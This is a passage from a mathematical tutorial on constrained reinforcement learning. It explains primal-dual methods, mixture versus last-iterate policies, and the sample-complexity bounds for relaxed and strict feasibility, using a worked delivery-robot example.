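The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. A policy whose safety falls below b raises λ, which gives safety more weight in the next round, and a policy whose safety exceeds b lowers λ.

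For the two-speed robot with η = 1 and U = 20, driving fast is best while λ is below 1.5. Driving fast misses the threshold by 0.3, so λ climbs from 0 to 1.5 in five steps of 0.3. At 1.5 the two speeds tie. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of driving slowly, the robot exceeds the threshold by 0.1 and λ drops to 1.4, which makes driving fast best again. From then on λ cycles through 1.4, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. The robot drives fast only at 1.4, so it drives fast in one round out of four, which matches the optimal q = 0.25.

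The match does not depend on the particular numbers in this example. Until λ hits an end of its range, it equals η times the total shortfall so far, with surpluses subtracted, so if λ stays bounded, the average shortfall must shrink towards zero. After 100 rounds λ is 1.6, so the average policy violates the constraint by 1.6/100 = 0.016, and after 1,000 rounds by 0.0016. Most of this violation comes from the first five rounds, which are all fast.

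The cap U has to be above λ*. With U = 1, the multiplier would stick at 1 and the robot would drive fast in every round. A cap is also useful when no policy can meet the threshold, as with b = 0.95, because λ would otherwise grow forever. Instead, λ stops at U and the robot keeps driving slowly.

### Why the average policy is nearly optimal

The proof compares each round's policy with π* and then bounds how badly the multiplier updates can do. Write gₜ = V_c(πₜ) − b for the safety surplus in round t. Since πₜ maximises the weighted objective, it does at least as well on it as π*:

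V_r(πₜ) + λₜgₜ ≥ V_r(π*) + λₜ(V_c(π*) − b) ≥ V_r(π*).

The second inequality holds because π* meets the constraint. So πₜ loses at most λₜgₜ of reward. Now pick any fixed λ in [0, U], subtract λgₜ from both sides of that statement, and average over T rounds. If π̄ is a policy whose reward and safety values are the averages over the rounds, then

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄) + λ(b − V_c(π̄)) ≤ R(λ)/T, where R(λ) = Σₜ (λₜ − λ)gₜ.

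The regret of the multiplier updates, R(λ), measures how much larger the sum of λₜgₜ is than it would have been with λ fixed throughout.

To bound the regret, follow the squared distance between λₜ and λ. Moving a number to the nearer end of [0, U] never takes it further from a point inside that range, so

(λₜ₊₁ − λ)² ≤ (λₜ − ηgₜ − λ)² = (λₜ − λ)² − 2η(λₜ − λ)gₜ + η²gₜ².

Rearrange this to isolate (λₜ − λ)gₜ and sum over the rounds. The squared distances cancel in pairs except for the first, which is at most U², and a last one that only helps. Each gₜ is at most 1/(1−γ) in size. Therefore

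R(λ) ≤ U²/(2η) + ηT/(2(1−γ)²).

Small steps make the first term large, because λ changes slowly, and large steps make the second term large. The two terms balance at η = U(1−γ)/√T, which gives R(λ) ≤ U√T/(1−γ).

Two choices of λ finish the proof. With λ = 0, the sub-optimality gap is at most U/((1−γ)√T). With λ = U, the same bound holds for the gap plus U times the violation, so the conversion lemma from the previous section bounds the violation by U/((1−γ)(U−λ*)√T). Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

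Theorem 1 of Vaswani and colleagues turns this into a recipe. For a target error ε and any U > λ*, run the loop for

T = (4U² / (ε²(1−γ)²)) · (1 + 1/(U−λ*)²)

rounds with η = U(1−γ)/√T. The average policy then has a gap and a violation of at most ε each. Their version also rounds λ to a grid after every update, which later helps with the statistics, and the recipe reserves half of ε for the rounding error. The grid has to be fine enough for that. The theorem concerns the model on which the loop runs, so error from estimating that model comes on top.

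For the robot with U = 20 and ε = 0.01, T is about 16 million and η is about 0.005. With U = 3, T would be about 520,000. Yet the loop with η = 1 brings the violation down to 0.01 after 160 rounds. The recipe uses far more rounds because it has to cover the worst CMDP with the same U, and the robot is a very easy one.

In other problems, a large step can substantially reduce the reward. Suppose the robot again has a medium speed, with a reward of 0.7 and a safety value of 0.8, and b = 0.85. The best policy splits trips evenly between medium and slow, for a reward of 0.55. With η = 60, one fast round raises λ from 0 to 21, and seven slow rounds bring it back to 0 in steps of 3. The multiplier never falls between 1 and 3, where medium speed is best. The average policy therefore mixes fast and slow trips, which meets the threshold exactly but earns only 0.475.

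When the margin ζ is unknown, Vaswani and colleagues set U in proportion to 1/((1−γ)ε), and the number of rounds rises from order ε⁻² to order ε⁻⁴. All rounds reuse the same estimated model, so the extra rounds need more computing time but no more samples.

### What a mixture policy is

The policy π̄ in the proof is a mixture policy. At the start of each episode, it draws one of the T policies uniformly at random and follows it to the end. Its expected totals therefore equal the averages used in the proof.

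Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state differs from mixing the policies. Suppose a robot's delivery has two legs and earns a bonus only if the robot drives fast on both. An even mixture of "always fast" and "always slow" earns the bonus half the time. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that tosses a fair coin on each leg, which earns the bonus a quarter of the time because the tosses are independent. Getting one stationary policy with the mixture's values requires averaging the occupancy measures and recovering the action probabilities from the result. This weights each policy's choice in a state by how often that policy reaches the state. Only "always fast" reaches the state that follows a fast first leg, so the recovered policy drives fast again there. The calculation is easy in a small CMDP but impractical when the policies are neural networks.

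Without last-iterate convergence, the operator has to store all T policies and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, along with the more serious one that the constraint holds only on average over the draw. After 100 rounds of the robot's loop, 29 of the stored policies are "always fast" and 71 are "always slow". Drawing a new policy for every trip gives a safety value of 0.784, but an operator who draws once and keeps that policy for a year has a 29 per cent chance of getting a robot that crashes on half its trips.

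Each policy in the store maximises a linear objective, so none comes near the optimal q = 0.25, even with a smaller step size or a longer run. The policy from the last round, which practitioners usually keep, is no safer than the rest. When training happens in the real environment, the unsafe rounds also cause real collisions.

### Making the last policy converge

In each round, most practical algorithms take one step towards a better policy and then one step on the multiplier, rather than solving an MDP. In its simplest form, the natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's expected total under the current weighted reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. The robot's q then moves smoothly and can take any value between 0 and 1.

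It may still not settle. Suppose λ is above 1.5 and q is falling. Once q drops below 0.25, the robot is safer than the constraint requires and λ starts to fall, but q keeps falling until λ is back at 1.5. By then q is well below 0.25, so λ continues to fall past 1.5, and the pair circles its target values. Lu and colleagues ran a standard method of this kind on a one-step problem with two actions and one constraint, the same problem as the robot's but with different numbers, and its policies oscillated in this way.

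One cure is to add a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy to the objective, which makes the best policy for each λ unique. For the robot it satisfies

q/(1−q) = exp((0.6 − 0.4λ)/τ).

With τ = 0.1, the best policy at λ ≈ 1.77 is exactly q = 0.25. But a small τ makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. An error of 0.01 in λ moves q by about 0.0075 when τ = 0.1 and by about ten times as much when τ = 0.01. A large τ loses reward, because in most problems the bonus also spreads probability over actions unrelated to the constraint.

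Lu and colleagues build on dual descent, which goes back to the original loop but solves the problem with the entropy bonus in each round. An inner loop of natural gradient steps finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ, and the method uses that policy's safety value to update λ. Once λ converges, the method solves the problem again at the final λ and returns the single resulting policy.

They also add μλ²/2 to the function of λ that the updates minimise. This makes errors from early rounds fade geometrically instead of accumulating, and cuts the number of gradient evaluations from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻², up to logarithmic factors. However, the extra term also makes the method accept a shortfall of about μλ*. Minimising λ(V_c − b) + μλ²/2 over λ ≥ 0 gives minus the squared shortfall divided by 2μ, so the method in effect applies the squared penalty of the previous section with β =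 1/(2μ). For the robot with μ = 0.01, the shortfall is roughly 0.015, or slightly more with the entropy bonus.

The inner loop can be dropped. If λ changes only a little in each round, the previous policy is close to the new target, and a single natural gradient step keeps it close. But the steps on λ then have to be of order ε⁴, which raises the iteration count to order ε⁻⁵. Starting from a nearly optimal policy for the first λ lowers the count to order ε⁻³·⁵, because the policy's error shrinks quadratically with each step when the policy is close to its target. With K policy steps per round, the count is of order ε^−(2 + 3/2ᴷ), so two steps give ε⁻²·⁷⁵.

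Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, had earlier proposed two methods without an inner loop. Their regularised method, RPG-PD, adds an entropy term for the policy and a squared term for the multiplier and updates both at once. Their optimistic method, OPG-PD, adds neither term. It damps the circling by taking a trial step with the latest gradients, then computing new gradients at the trial point and using those for the real step.

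| Method | Policy work per multiplier update | Gradient evaluations for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised, Ding and colleagues | one step | about ε⁻⁶ |
| Optimistic, Ding and colleagues | trial step and real step | about log²(1/ε) |
| Dual descent, Lu and colleagues | about log(1/ε) steps | about ε⁻² |
| The same without an inner loop | one step | about ε⁻⁵ |
| The same after a warm start | one step | about ε⁻³·⁵ |

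The optimistic method appears much better than the others, but its conditions are demanding. All optimal policies must visit the states with the same frequencies, and the process must be able to start in every state, so the delivery robot must have some chance of starting a trip at every point in the warehouse. The hidden constant also depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues warn that it may be unbounded. Their own results need only a positive margin ζ. Ding and colleagues say the regularised method needs no condition on the starting states, but Lu and colleagues list one.

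All the counts in the table assume exact values for every policy, so they measure computation, not how much data a learner needs. By this measure, dual descent with an inner loop has the same dependence on ε, up to logarithms, as the guarantee for averages. In theory, getting one deployable policy instead of a mixture takes little extra computation with the inner loop and rather more without it.

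In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating and its last policy violated the constraint. Both of their own methods satisfied the constraint by the end, and the regularised one earned slightly less reward, as expected from its entropy term. A multiplier under PID control, a rule from engineering that also reacts to the trend of the violation, hardly oscillated but ended up with a much lower reward. All four methods used the same step size, so the differences may reflect that choice more than the methods themselves.

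If the last policy converges, violation can also be ruled out entirely. Ding and colleagues train against a slightly higher threshold, b + δ, and prove that for small enough ε, some δ gives a last policy that meets the original threshold b and loses at most ε of reward. With a mixture of policies, training against the higher threshold would ensure only that the policies meet b on average.

### Updates without step sizes

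The theoretical step sizes depend on U, T and γ, but in practice people tune them by trial and error. Jain and colleagues compared methods on a grid world and found that the results of a standard primal-dual method varied widely with its settings. Settings that protect against the worst case tend to perform poorly on the specific problem being solved.

They start from a more general version of the proof above. When the policy improves gradually instead of being optimal in each round, the policy updates have a regret too. It measures how much better π* would have done than the learner's policies on the changing reward r + λₜc, in the states that π* visits. Any pair of update rules whose regrets both grow like √T gives an average gap and violation of order 1/√T, provided that λ stays in [0, U] with U above λ*.

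This leaves them free to choose rules that need no step size, and they take theirs from work on betting. For each state and action, the algorithm acts like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the action will turn out better than the policy's average. Let Aₜ be the action's advantage over that average in round t, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The bet for the next round is

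wₜ₊₁ = [ΣAᵢ / (t + 1 + T/2)] · (1 + ΣAᵢwᵢ),

with both sums over the rounds so far. The second factor is the gambler's current wealth, and the first is the fraction of it to bet. If an action keeps doing well, both factors grow and its probability rises quickly. If its results go back and forth, the fraction stays near zero. The new policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive bets, weighted by their probabilities under the initial policy. (The full rule also ignores negative advantages for actions on which the current bet is not positive.) A similar rule updates λ.

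The designer still has to supply T and U but no longer has to tune a step size. In the grid world, the method's results varied much less with its remaining settings. With linear approximation of the action values, the bounds on the average gap and the average violation each include a term for approximation error that more rounds do not remove. The remaining term is of order 1/((1−γ)³√T) for the gap and is smaller by a factor of 1/(1−γ) for the violation. The guarantee still covers only averages over the rounds, so the problem of the last policy remains.

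### Policies with general parameters

A robot that steers by camera needs a policy with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network, and must estimate everything from samples. Mondal and Aggarwal address this case in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) with a method called primal-dual accelerated natural policy gradient (PD-ANPG).

For a general policy, the natural gradient is, up to a factor of 1/(1−γ), the vector ω for which ω·∇log π(a | s) best predicts the advantage of each action under the reward r + λc. To get data for this regression, the algorithm runs the current policy and stops after each step with probability 1−γ. The state and action at which it stops are a random draw from the normalised occupancy measure, and the safety signals along the way add up to an unbiased estimate of V_c. The algorithm then estimates the advantage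 using two more runs of random length from that point. It solves the regression by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, averages the second half of the inner steps, and then updates θ and λ once.

Momentum helps here because errors in ω affect the policy mainly through their bias, the part that would remain on average, while random noise largely averages out over the rounds. Mondal and Aggarwal show that this bias shrinks as fast as it would if the regression had noiseless gradients, the case where momentum is most effective.

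About (1−γ)⁻⁷ε⁻² samples are enough to keep both the gap and the violation at most ε. The best earlier rate for general policies was about (1−γ)⁻⁸ε⁻⁴, so halving ε now takes four times as many samples instead of sixteen. No method can improve on the ε⁻² dependence. The bound still grows quickly with the effective horizon, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten million.

Two conditions limit how far this applies to real networks. First, the policy class may be unable to represent good enough updates, which leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Mondal and Aggarwal expect this error to be negligible for large networks. Second, they assume that every change of parameters changes the action probabilities by some minimum amount. This is false for a softmax over a table of scores, because adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged.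 Lu and colleagues note that the assumption also fails for softmax policies with linear scores in general. Large networks tend to have many redundant parameters, so the assumption seems doubtful for them too.

PD-ANPG again outputs a whole sequence of policies. Lu and colleagues list a 2026 method by the same two authors that gives a guarantee for the last policy, for a single constraint, with about ε⁻⁴ gradient evaluations. For softmax policies with linear scores, Lu and colleagues themselves get ε⁻³·⁵, but only if the approximation error is at most of order ε⁴, which is about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1.

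### Switching instead of weighting

CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, does not use a multiplier. In each round, it checks the safety value of the current policy. If the policy meets the threshold, within a tolerance, the next step optimizes only for reward; otherwise, it optimizes only for safety.

Suppose the robot's q goes up by 0.01 after each passed check and down by 0.01 after each failed one, with no tolerance. It climbs to 0.25, passes, moves to 0.26, fails, and then alternates between the two values, never missing the threshold by more than 0.004. Without a λ that builds up while the policy is unsafe, nothing makes q overshoot. But the steps have to be small. If the robot switched to the best policy for reward or for safety in each round, it would alternate between fast and slow and be unsafe half the time. A multiplier corrects that proportion automatically, because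 one fast round raises λ by as much as three slow rounds lower it.

An operator can also keep only the policies that passed the check, each of which is roughly safe on its own. When the check relies on samples, it is noisy, so a policy near the threshold can pass by chance.

According to Jain and colleagues, CRPO's average gap and violation both shrink like 1/√T with linear function approximation, whereas the violation of an earlier primal-dual method with natural gradients shrinks only like T^(−1/4). But CRPO was also sensitive to its settings in their grid world, and its theory requires quantities that a designer usually does not know. In the bounds that Mondal and Aggarwal collect, CRPO needs more samples with a softmax table, about ε⁻⁴ against ε⁻² for the earlier primal-dual method. With general policies both need about ε⁻⁶, but CRPO's dependence on the horizon is worse, at (1−γ)⁻¹³ against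 (1−γ)⁻⁸. These are upper bounds from different proofs, so part of the difference may come from the analysis.

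## Bounds from simulator samples with and without allowed violation

A learner with only a simulator has to run the primal-dual loop on an estimated model, whose errors affect both the reward value and the safety value. The number of samples needed to make these errors small enough depends mainly on whether the operator accepts a slight violation. A constrained problem takes about as many samples as an unconstrained one if a violation of up to ε is acceptable, but if no violation is acceptable, it can take hundreds of times as many, and in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

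Vaswani and colleagues proved both results with a single algorithm, which uses different settings for the two cases.

### From samples to a mixture policy

The algorithm has five steps:

1. draw N next states from the simulator for every state-action pair, and form the estimated model P̂;
2. add to each reward r(s, a) a small random number between 0 and ω;
3. replace the threshold b with a shifted threshold b′;
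4. run the primal-dual loop on P̂ with these rewards and this threshold, rounding λ after each update to the nearest point on a fixed grid between 0 and U;
5. return the mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The learner calls the simulator only in the first step, so it uses SA·N samples in total, however many rounds the loop takes. The proof assumes the learner knows r and c. Learning them from samples is easier than learning the transitions and would not change the leading terms.

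The method adds noise to the rewards and rounds the multiplier for statistical reasons.

### Judging a policy on the data that selected it

Suppose the robot can choose among 100 routes, each with a true 0.8 probability of a clean arrival, and the engineers simulate each route 100 times. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so the highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.9. A learner that picks the safest-looking route will therefore estimate its safety value at about 0.9, although the true value is 0.8. The estimate for any route fixed in advance is unbiased, but using the same samples to choose a route and assess it makes the chosen route look safer than it is.

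The optimal policy π* depends on the true model and not on the samples, so the standard inequalities for averages of independent draws apply to it. They don't apply directly to the policies that the loop finds, because those depend on the samples. One remedy is to bound the estimation error for all policies at once, but there are Aˢ deterministic policies, and the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of that number, which adds a factor of about S.

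Vaswani and colleagues avoid the extra factor with an argument that others had developed for unconstrained MDPs. For one state-action pair (s, a), they copy the estimated model but make action a keep the process in state s and give a fixed reward u. The copy does not use the samples for that pair, so its best policy is independent of them. For the right value of u, the copy's best policy is also the best policy in the original estimated model. That value depends on the omitted samples, so the proof uses a fine grid of values instead. Each value gives one candidate policy. With an added term logarithmic in the number of candidates, the standard inequalities hold for all of them, including the learned policy if it is one of them.

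The learned policy is sure to be on the list only if a small error in u leaves the best policy unchanged. This requires the best action in each state to be better than the second-best by some definite gap. A tie leaves no gap, and ties are normal in a CMDP. The robot's two speeds, for example, tie at λ* = 1.5, which is exactly the value the multiplier approaches. The random perturbation moves the tie to an unpredictable value, such as 1.503, but the loop could still land arbitrarily close to it if λ were unrestricted. The grid limits λ to finitely many values, and with high probability none of them is too close to a tie.

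The guaranteed gap is of order ωδ(1−γ)/(SA²), divided by the number of grid points. For a problem with 10 states and 5 actions, it can be around 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect reliably, so the proof describes an idealised computation. But the number of samples depends on the gap only through its logarithm, and the same is true of the number of grid points, which may be in the millions.

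### How fast the estimates improve

With these devices in place, the estimation error has the same order for π* and for the learned mixture π̄. For each of them, with high probability, the values under the true and the estimated model differ by at most about

1/√(N(1−γ)³),

up to constants and logarithms. This applies to the reward value and the safety value separately, even though each round's policy was chosen to maximise a weighted sum of the two.

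The power of 1−γ comes from how errors add up along a run. At each step, the estimate of the next state's average value is off by about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so σ is at most 1/(1−γ). Adding these errors over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps gives a total error of at most about 1/((1−γ)²√N).

This is too pessimistic, because σ cannot be that large at every step. The values of σ² along a run add up to roughly the variance of the run's total, which is at most 1/(1−γ)². Over 1/(1−γ) steps, the average σ² is therefore at most about 1/(1−γ), so a typical σ is at most about 1/√(1−γ). Multiplying this by the number of steps and dividing by √N gives the rate above. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.5, this reduces the required N from 40,000 to 4,000.

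### Splitting the lost reward

Write V̂ for values under the estimated model, and π̂* for its best policy subject to V̂_c ≥ b′. Leaving the perturbation aside, the sub-optimality gap of π̄ is the sum of four differences:

- V_r(π*) − V̂_r(π*), the estimation error for the optimal policy;
- V̂_r(π*) − V̂_r(π̂*), the effect of the shifted threshold;
- V̂_r(π̂*) − V̂_r(π̄), the optimisation error left by the loop;
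- V̂_r(π̄) − V_r(π̄), the estimation error for the learned policy.

More rounds reduce the optimisation error, and more samples reduce the two estimation errors. Perturbing the rewards adds at most 2ω/(1−γ). The remaining difference, the effect of the threshold, depends on whether π* still meets the constraint in the estimated model. If it does, this difference is at most zero, because π̂* is the best policy that meets the constraint in that model. If it does not, the learner has to choose a worse policy.

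### Relaxed feasibility: loosening the threshold

When the operator allows a violation of ε, Vaswani and colleagues set b′ = b − 3ε/8. As long as the estimate of V_c(π*) is off by no more than 3ε/8, π* meets the loosened constraint and the effect of the threshold costs nothing. They divide the tolerance as follows:

| Source | Lost reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed rewards | ε/4 | none |
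| Loosened threshold | none | 3ε/8 |
| Optimisation error | ε/4 | ε/4 |
| Estimation error for π* | ε/4 | none |
| Estimation error for π̄ | ε/4 | 3ε/8 |
| Total | ε | ε |

Every estimation error therefore has to be of order ε. Setting 1/√(N(1−γ)³) equal to ε gives N of order 1/((1−γ)³ε²), and the total is about

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²).

An unconstrained MDP is a CMDP in which every policy meets the constraint. Solving one already takes this many samples, so the bound can be improved only in constants and logarithms.

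For the robot with ε = 0.04, the loosened threshold is 0.785. If both safety estimates are too low by 0.015, the learner computes q = 0.25, the true optimum. If they are exact, it computes q = 0.2875 and misses the real threshold by 0.015. If they are too high by 0.015, it computes q = 0.325 and misses by 0.03. The method protects the reward by aiming slightly below the real threshold, so the operator should usually expect a small violation.

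Loosening the threshold also helps when the original one leaves no margin. With b = 0.9, only "always slow" is safe enough, and if its safety were estimated at 0.89, no policy would appear to meet the threshold. A threshold of 0.885 keeps "always slow" feasible. It also creates some margin in the estimated problem, which bounds the multiplier at order 1/(ε(1−γ)), so the bound on the number of samples doesn't depend on ζ.

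### Strict feasibility: tightening the threshold

A learner that keeps the original threshold in the estimated model can still violate the constraint. With that threshold, the robot's learner would choose q above 0.25 whenever the estimated safety of the policy q = 0.25 exceeded 0.8. This happens about half the time, however many samples are used, although more samples make the violations smaller.

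The remedy is to tighten the threshold to b′ = b + Δ. The loop then returns a policy π̄ with V̂_c(π̄) of at least b + Δ minus the optimisation error. If the estimation and optimisation errors sum to at most Δ, then V_c(π̄) ≥ b.

Suppose the robot's engineers choose Δ = 0.02. With exact estimates, the threshold of 0.82 gives q = 0.2 and a reward value of 0.52. The loss of 0.03 from the optimum of 0.55 equals λ*Δ = 1.5 × 0.02. With 900 samples for each speed, there is about a one per cent chance that the estimate for q = 0.25 is more than 0.02 too high. To halve Δ with the same confidence, the engineers would need four times as many samples.

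The loss can be twice λ*Δ. If both safety estimates are too low by 0.02, at 0.88 and 0.48, the learner chooses q = 0.15 and earns 0.49, which is 0.06 below the optimum. In general, the estimated safety value of π* may be as low as b − Δ, so π* may fall short of the tightened constraint by 2Δ. Each unit of shortfall lowers the reward by at most λ*, where λ* is now the multiplier of the estimated problem, so the tightened threshold lowers the reward by at most 2λ*Δ.

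The required number of samples follows in three steps. The bound on the multiplier puts λ* at order 1/(ζ(1−γ)) at most, provided that tightening and estimation error use up no more than half of the margin. To keep 2λ*Δ within order ε, the learner must then choose

Δ of order ε(1−γ)ζ.

Finally, the error in the safety values has to be smaller than Δ, so 1/√(N(1−γ)³) has to be of order ε(1−γ)ζ. Solving for N and multiplying by SA gives

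SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The reward values still need an accuracy of only ε. All the extra samples go into measuring safety more precisely.

Vaswani and colleagues note that the learner need not know ζ in advance. It can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 from about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) additional samples, which never increases the order of the total number of samples.

Even this "strict" guarantee holds only with high probability over the samples, and only for the mixture's average safety value.

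### What the difference amounts to

The leading terms, without constants and logarithms, are as follows for a problem with 10 states and 5 actions:

| γ | ε | ζ | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1 | 800,000 | 80 million |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| 0.99 | 5 | 10 | 2 million | 200 million |

In the first row, each of the 50 pairs needs 4,000 samples in the relaxed case and 400,000 in the strict one. The strict formula is 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times the relaxed one. Since values go up to 1/(1−γ), the product (1−γ)ζ is the margin as a share of the largest possible safety value. This share is 10 per cent in the first and last rows, so ruling out violations multiplies the number of samples by 100 in both. With a margin of 1 per cent, as in the third row, the factor is 10,000. The operator can reduce the factor by lowering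 the threshold, if the threshold is negotiable.

These figures show how the number of samples scales and are not estimates of how many an actual project would need. Restoring the proof's constants and logarithms, with δ = 0.01, multiplies the relaxed figure in the first row by more than 200,000. The proof covers every CMDP of that size, and most problems should need far fewer samples than its bound.

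### Why zero violation costs more in the worst case

Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order as the strict bound, so the strict bound's size comes from the problem itself, not from the reward the learner gives up by tightening the threshold.

They give the intuition with two actions and a single decision. The rewarding action has a reward value of 1/(1−γ) and a safety value of b − ζ. The safe action has a reward value of 0 and a safety value of b + ζ. The best policy chooses each half the time and earns 1/(2(1−γ)). Now suppose the learner underestimates the safe action by ε′ and has everything else right. The best policy then appears to miss the threshold, so the learner rejects it and chooses the safe action more often, with probability ζ/(2ζ − ε′). The loss is about

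ε′ / (4ζ(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, an error of 0.2 in the safety value reduces the reward by about 0.56. To keep the loss below ε, the learner must know the safety value to within order ε(1−γ)ζ, the same quantity as Δ in the upper bound.

The full proof hides such an error among many states. A tree of deterministic moves leads from the starting state to any of S + 1 places. At each place, the policy chooses between a safe branch, which earns nothing and has a safety value of about b + ζ, and a rewarding branch, whose safety value is below b by an amount of order ζ. The rewarding branch earns 1 per step until the process leaves it, and the choice among A actions affects the chance of leaving.

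In the reference problem, all these actions are equally good, except at one place that is slightly better than the rest. In each of SA alternative problems, a single action somewhere else is better still, because it makes leaving less likely. The probability of leaving differs only by order (1−γ)²ε′, where ε′ = ε(1−γ)ζ, and this raises the reward and safety values of that branch by only about ε′. But because the branch is safer, a policy can take it more often without violating the constraint, which raises the best achievable reward by order ε. A learner that must never violate the constraint and must come within ε of the optimum therefore has to find the best action.

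Finding the special action requires distinguishing chances of leaving that are of order 1−γ and differ by order (1−γ)²ε′. Telling apart two probabilities near p that differ by D takes about p/D² trials, which here is 1/((1−γ)³ε′²). Any of the SA state-action pairs could be the special one, so the total is SA/((1−γ)³ε′²), which equals SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

A learner that may violate the constraint by up to ε can ignore the special action. Its slack is 1/((1−γ)ζ) times ε′, so it can take some other rewarding branch equally often and stay within the tolerance.

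The theorem requires γ close to 1 and a small ε, and it concerns the hardest problem with a given margin, so other problems may be easier. The upper bound uses ζ mainly to bound λ*, and the true multiplier can be much smaller than that bound, as it is for the robot. A designer with a better bound on λ* could choose Δ of order ε/λ*. If λ* is above 1 and Δ stays well below ζ, the derivation above would then give about λ*²/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per pair. However, it is difficult to get such a bound without first solving the problem.

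### The earlier bound and its extra factor of S

A year earlier, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2021) studied the same question for tasks with a fixed horizon H in *Learning with Safety Constraints*. They too were concerned that the estimated model might have no feasible policy. They put a confidence interval around every estimated transition probability instead of shifting the threshold, then used a linear program to choose the policy and the model together, with the model being whichever one within the intervals allows the most reward. The program has a solution if the true model lies within the intervals and some policy meets the constraint in the true model.

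For the robot, this has the same effect as loosening the threshold. With intervals of ±0.03 around exact estimates, the program uses safety values of 0.93 and 0.53 and returns q = 0.325. The true safety value at this q is 0.77, which is 0.03 below the threshold.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues prove that the gap and the violation are both at most ε, for small enough ε, with a total of

256 · S²AH³/ε² · log(12(M+2)SAH/δ)

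samples, where M is the number of constraints. The constraints appear only inside the logarithm, because the proof bounds the error for each one separately and adds up the chances of failure. With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10 and δ = 0.01, going from one constraint to a hundred raises the bound by about a quarter. A power grid or a communication network may have very many constraints, so this is encouraging for such applications.

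The bound has a factor of S² because it covers all policies at once. Proofs for unconstrained MDPs avoid this factor by using the Bellman equation, which describes the optimal policy state by state, but a constrained optimum has no such description. In the loop used by Vaswani and colleagues, each round's policy is the optimum of an unconstrained MDP, so the sharper argument applies, but their proof works only for this kind of loop. For an arbitrary CMDP solver, such as a linear program, applied to the estimated model, they report a relaxed bound of S²A/((1−γ)³ε²) and leave improving it to future work.

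The gain matters mostly for large problems. With a million states, estimating the values of policies takes far fewer samples than accurately estimating each of the S²A transition probabilities. The older theorem has much smaller constants, so for a problem with ten states it may well guarantee the same accuracy from fewer samples.

The best previous bound for strict feasibility came from Bai and colleagues (2021), but it looked better than it was because they normalised values to lie between 0 and 1. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the bound on the usual scale is of order SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²), worse by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

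### Large state spaces

A bound that grows with the number of states S is too large to be useful for a robot whose states are camera images. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) gives bounds that depend on the number of features d instead of the numbers of states and actions. It assumes that the reward, the safety signal and the transition probabilities are all linear functions of d known features of the state-action pair. The learner can then sample roughly d representative pairs and extrapolate to the rest.

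The estimated transition model drops out of the algorithm. In each round, the learner runs an ordinary reinforcement learning method on the stored samples with the reward r + λc, estimates the safety value of the resulting policy from the same samples, and updates λ. If f bounds the error of both subroutines, the main theorem gives the following:

- with b′ = b − 2f, the gap is at most 4f and the violation at most 6f;
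- with b′ = b + 4f, the violation is zero and the gap is at most 16f/(ζ(1−γ)), provided f is no more than ζ/6.

The theorem holds for any choice of subroutines. When no constraint violation is allowed, it bounds the lost reward by the subroutines' error times a factor of order 1/(ζ(1−γ)).

With suitable subroutines, Liu and colleagues obtain sample bounds of d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for relaxed feasibility and d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The relaxed bound is within a factor of 1/(1−γ) of a known lower bound for unconstrained linear MDPs. They conjecture that the strict bound is also loose only in its dependence on 1−γ, but do not prove a lower bound for it. With 20 features and γ = 0.9, the linear bound is smaller than the bound for individual states once there are more than 4,000 state-action pairs. A separate analysis for finite state spaces recovers the rates of Vaswani and colleagues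 without estimating a model.

The linearity assumption is strong. It requires knowing in advance features in which the dynamics and both signals are linear, and choosing the wrong features causes an error that more samples do not reduce.

### Long-run averages

Discounting suits a robot that makes a single trip better than one that runs for years and whose operator cares about collisions per day. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies CMDPs in which the reward value and the safety value are averages per step over unlimited time. All values lie between 0 and 1, and two other quantities take the place of γ in setting the scale. The transient time B bounds the expected number of steps before the process settles into the states it keeps revisiting. The bias span, written h here, bounds the total advantage of starting in one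 state instead of another.

The method solves a discounted problem with γ so close to 1 that discounted and long-run averages nearly agree. In the relaxed case, it sets 1−γ to ε/(16(B+h)). The algorithm is otherwise the same as that of Vaswani and colleagues, with perturbed rewards, a grid for λ and a shifted threshold. The proof tracks the variance along a run more carefully, because inserting this γ into the discounted bounds would give far too many samples.

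| Setting | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, Vaswani and colleagues | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Fixed horizon, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | S²AH³/ε² | not covered |
| Discounted with d features, Liu and colleagues | d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |
| Long-run average, Wei and colleagues | SA(B+h)/ε² | SA(B+h)/(ε²ζ²) |

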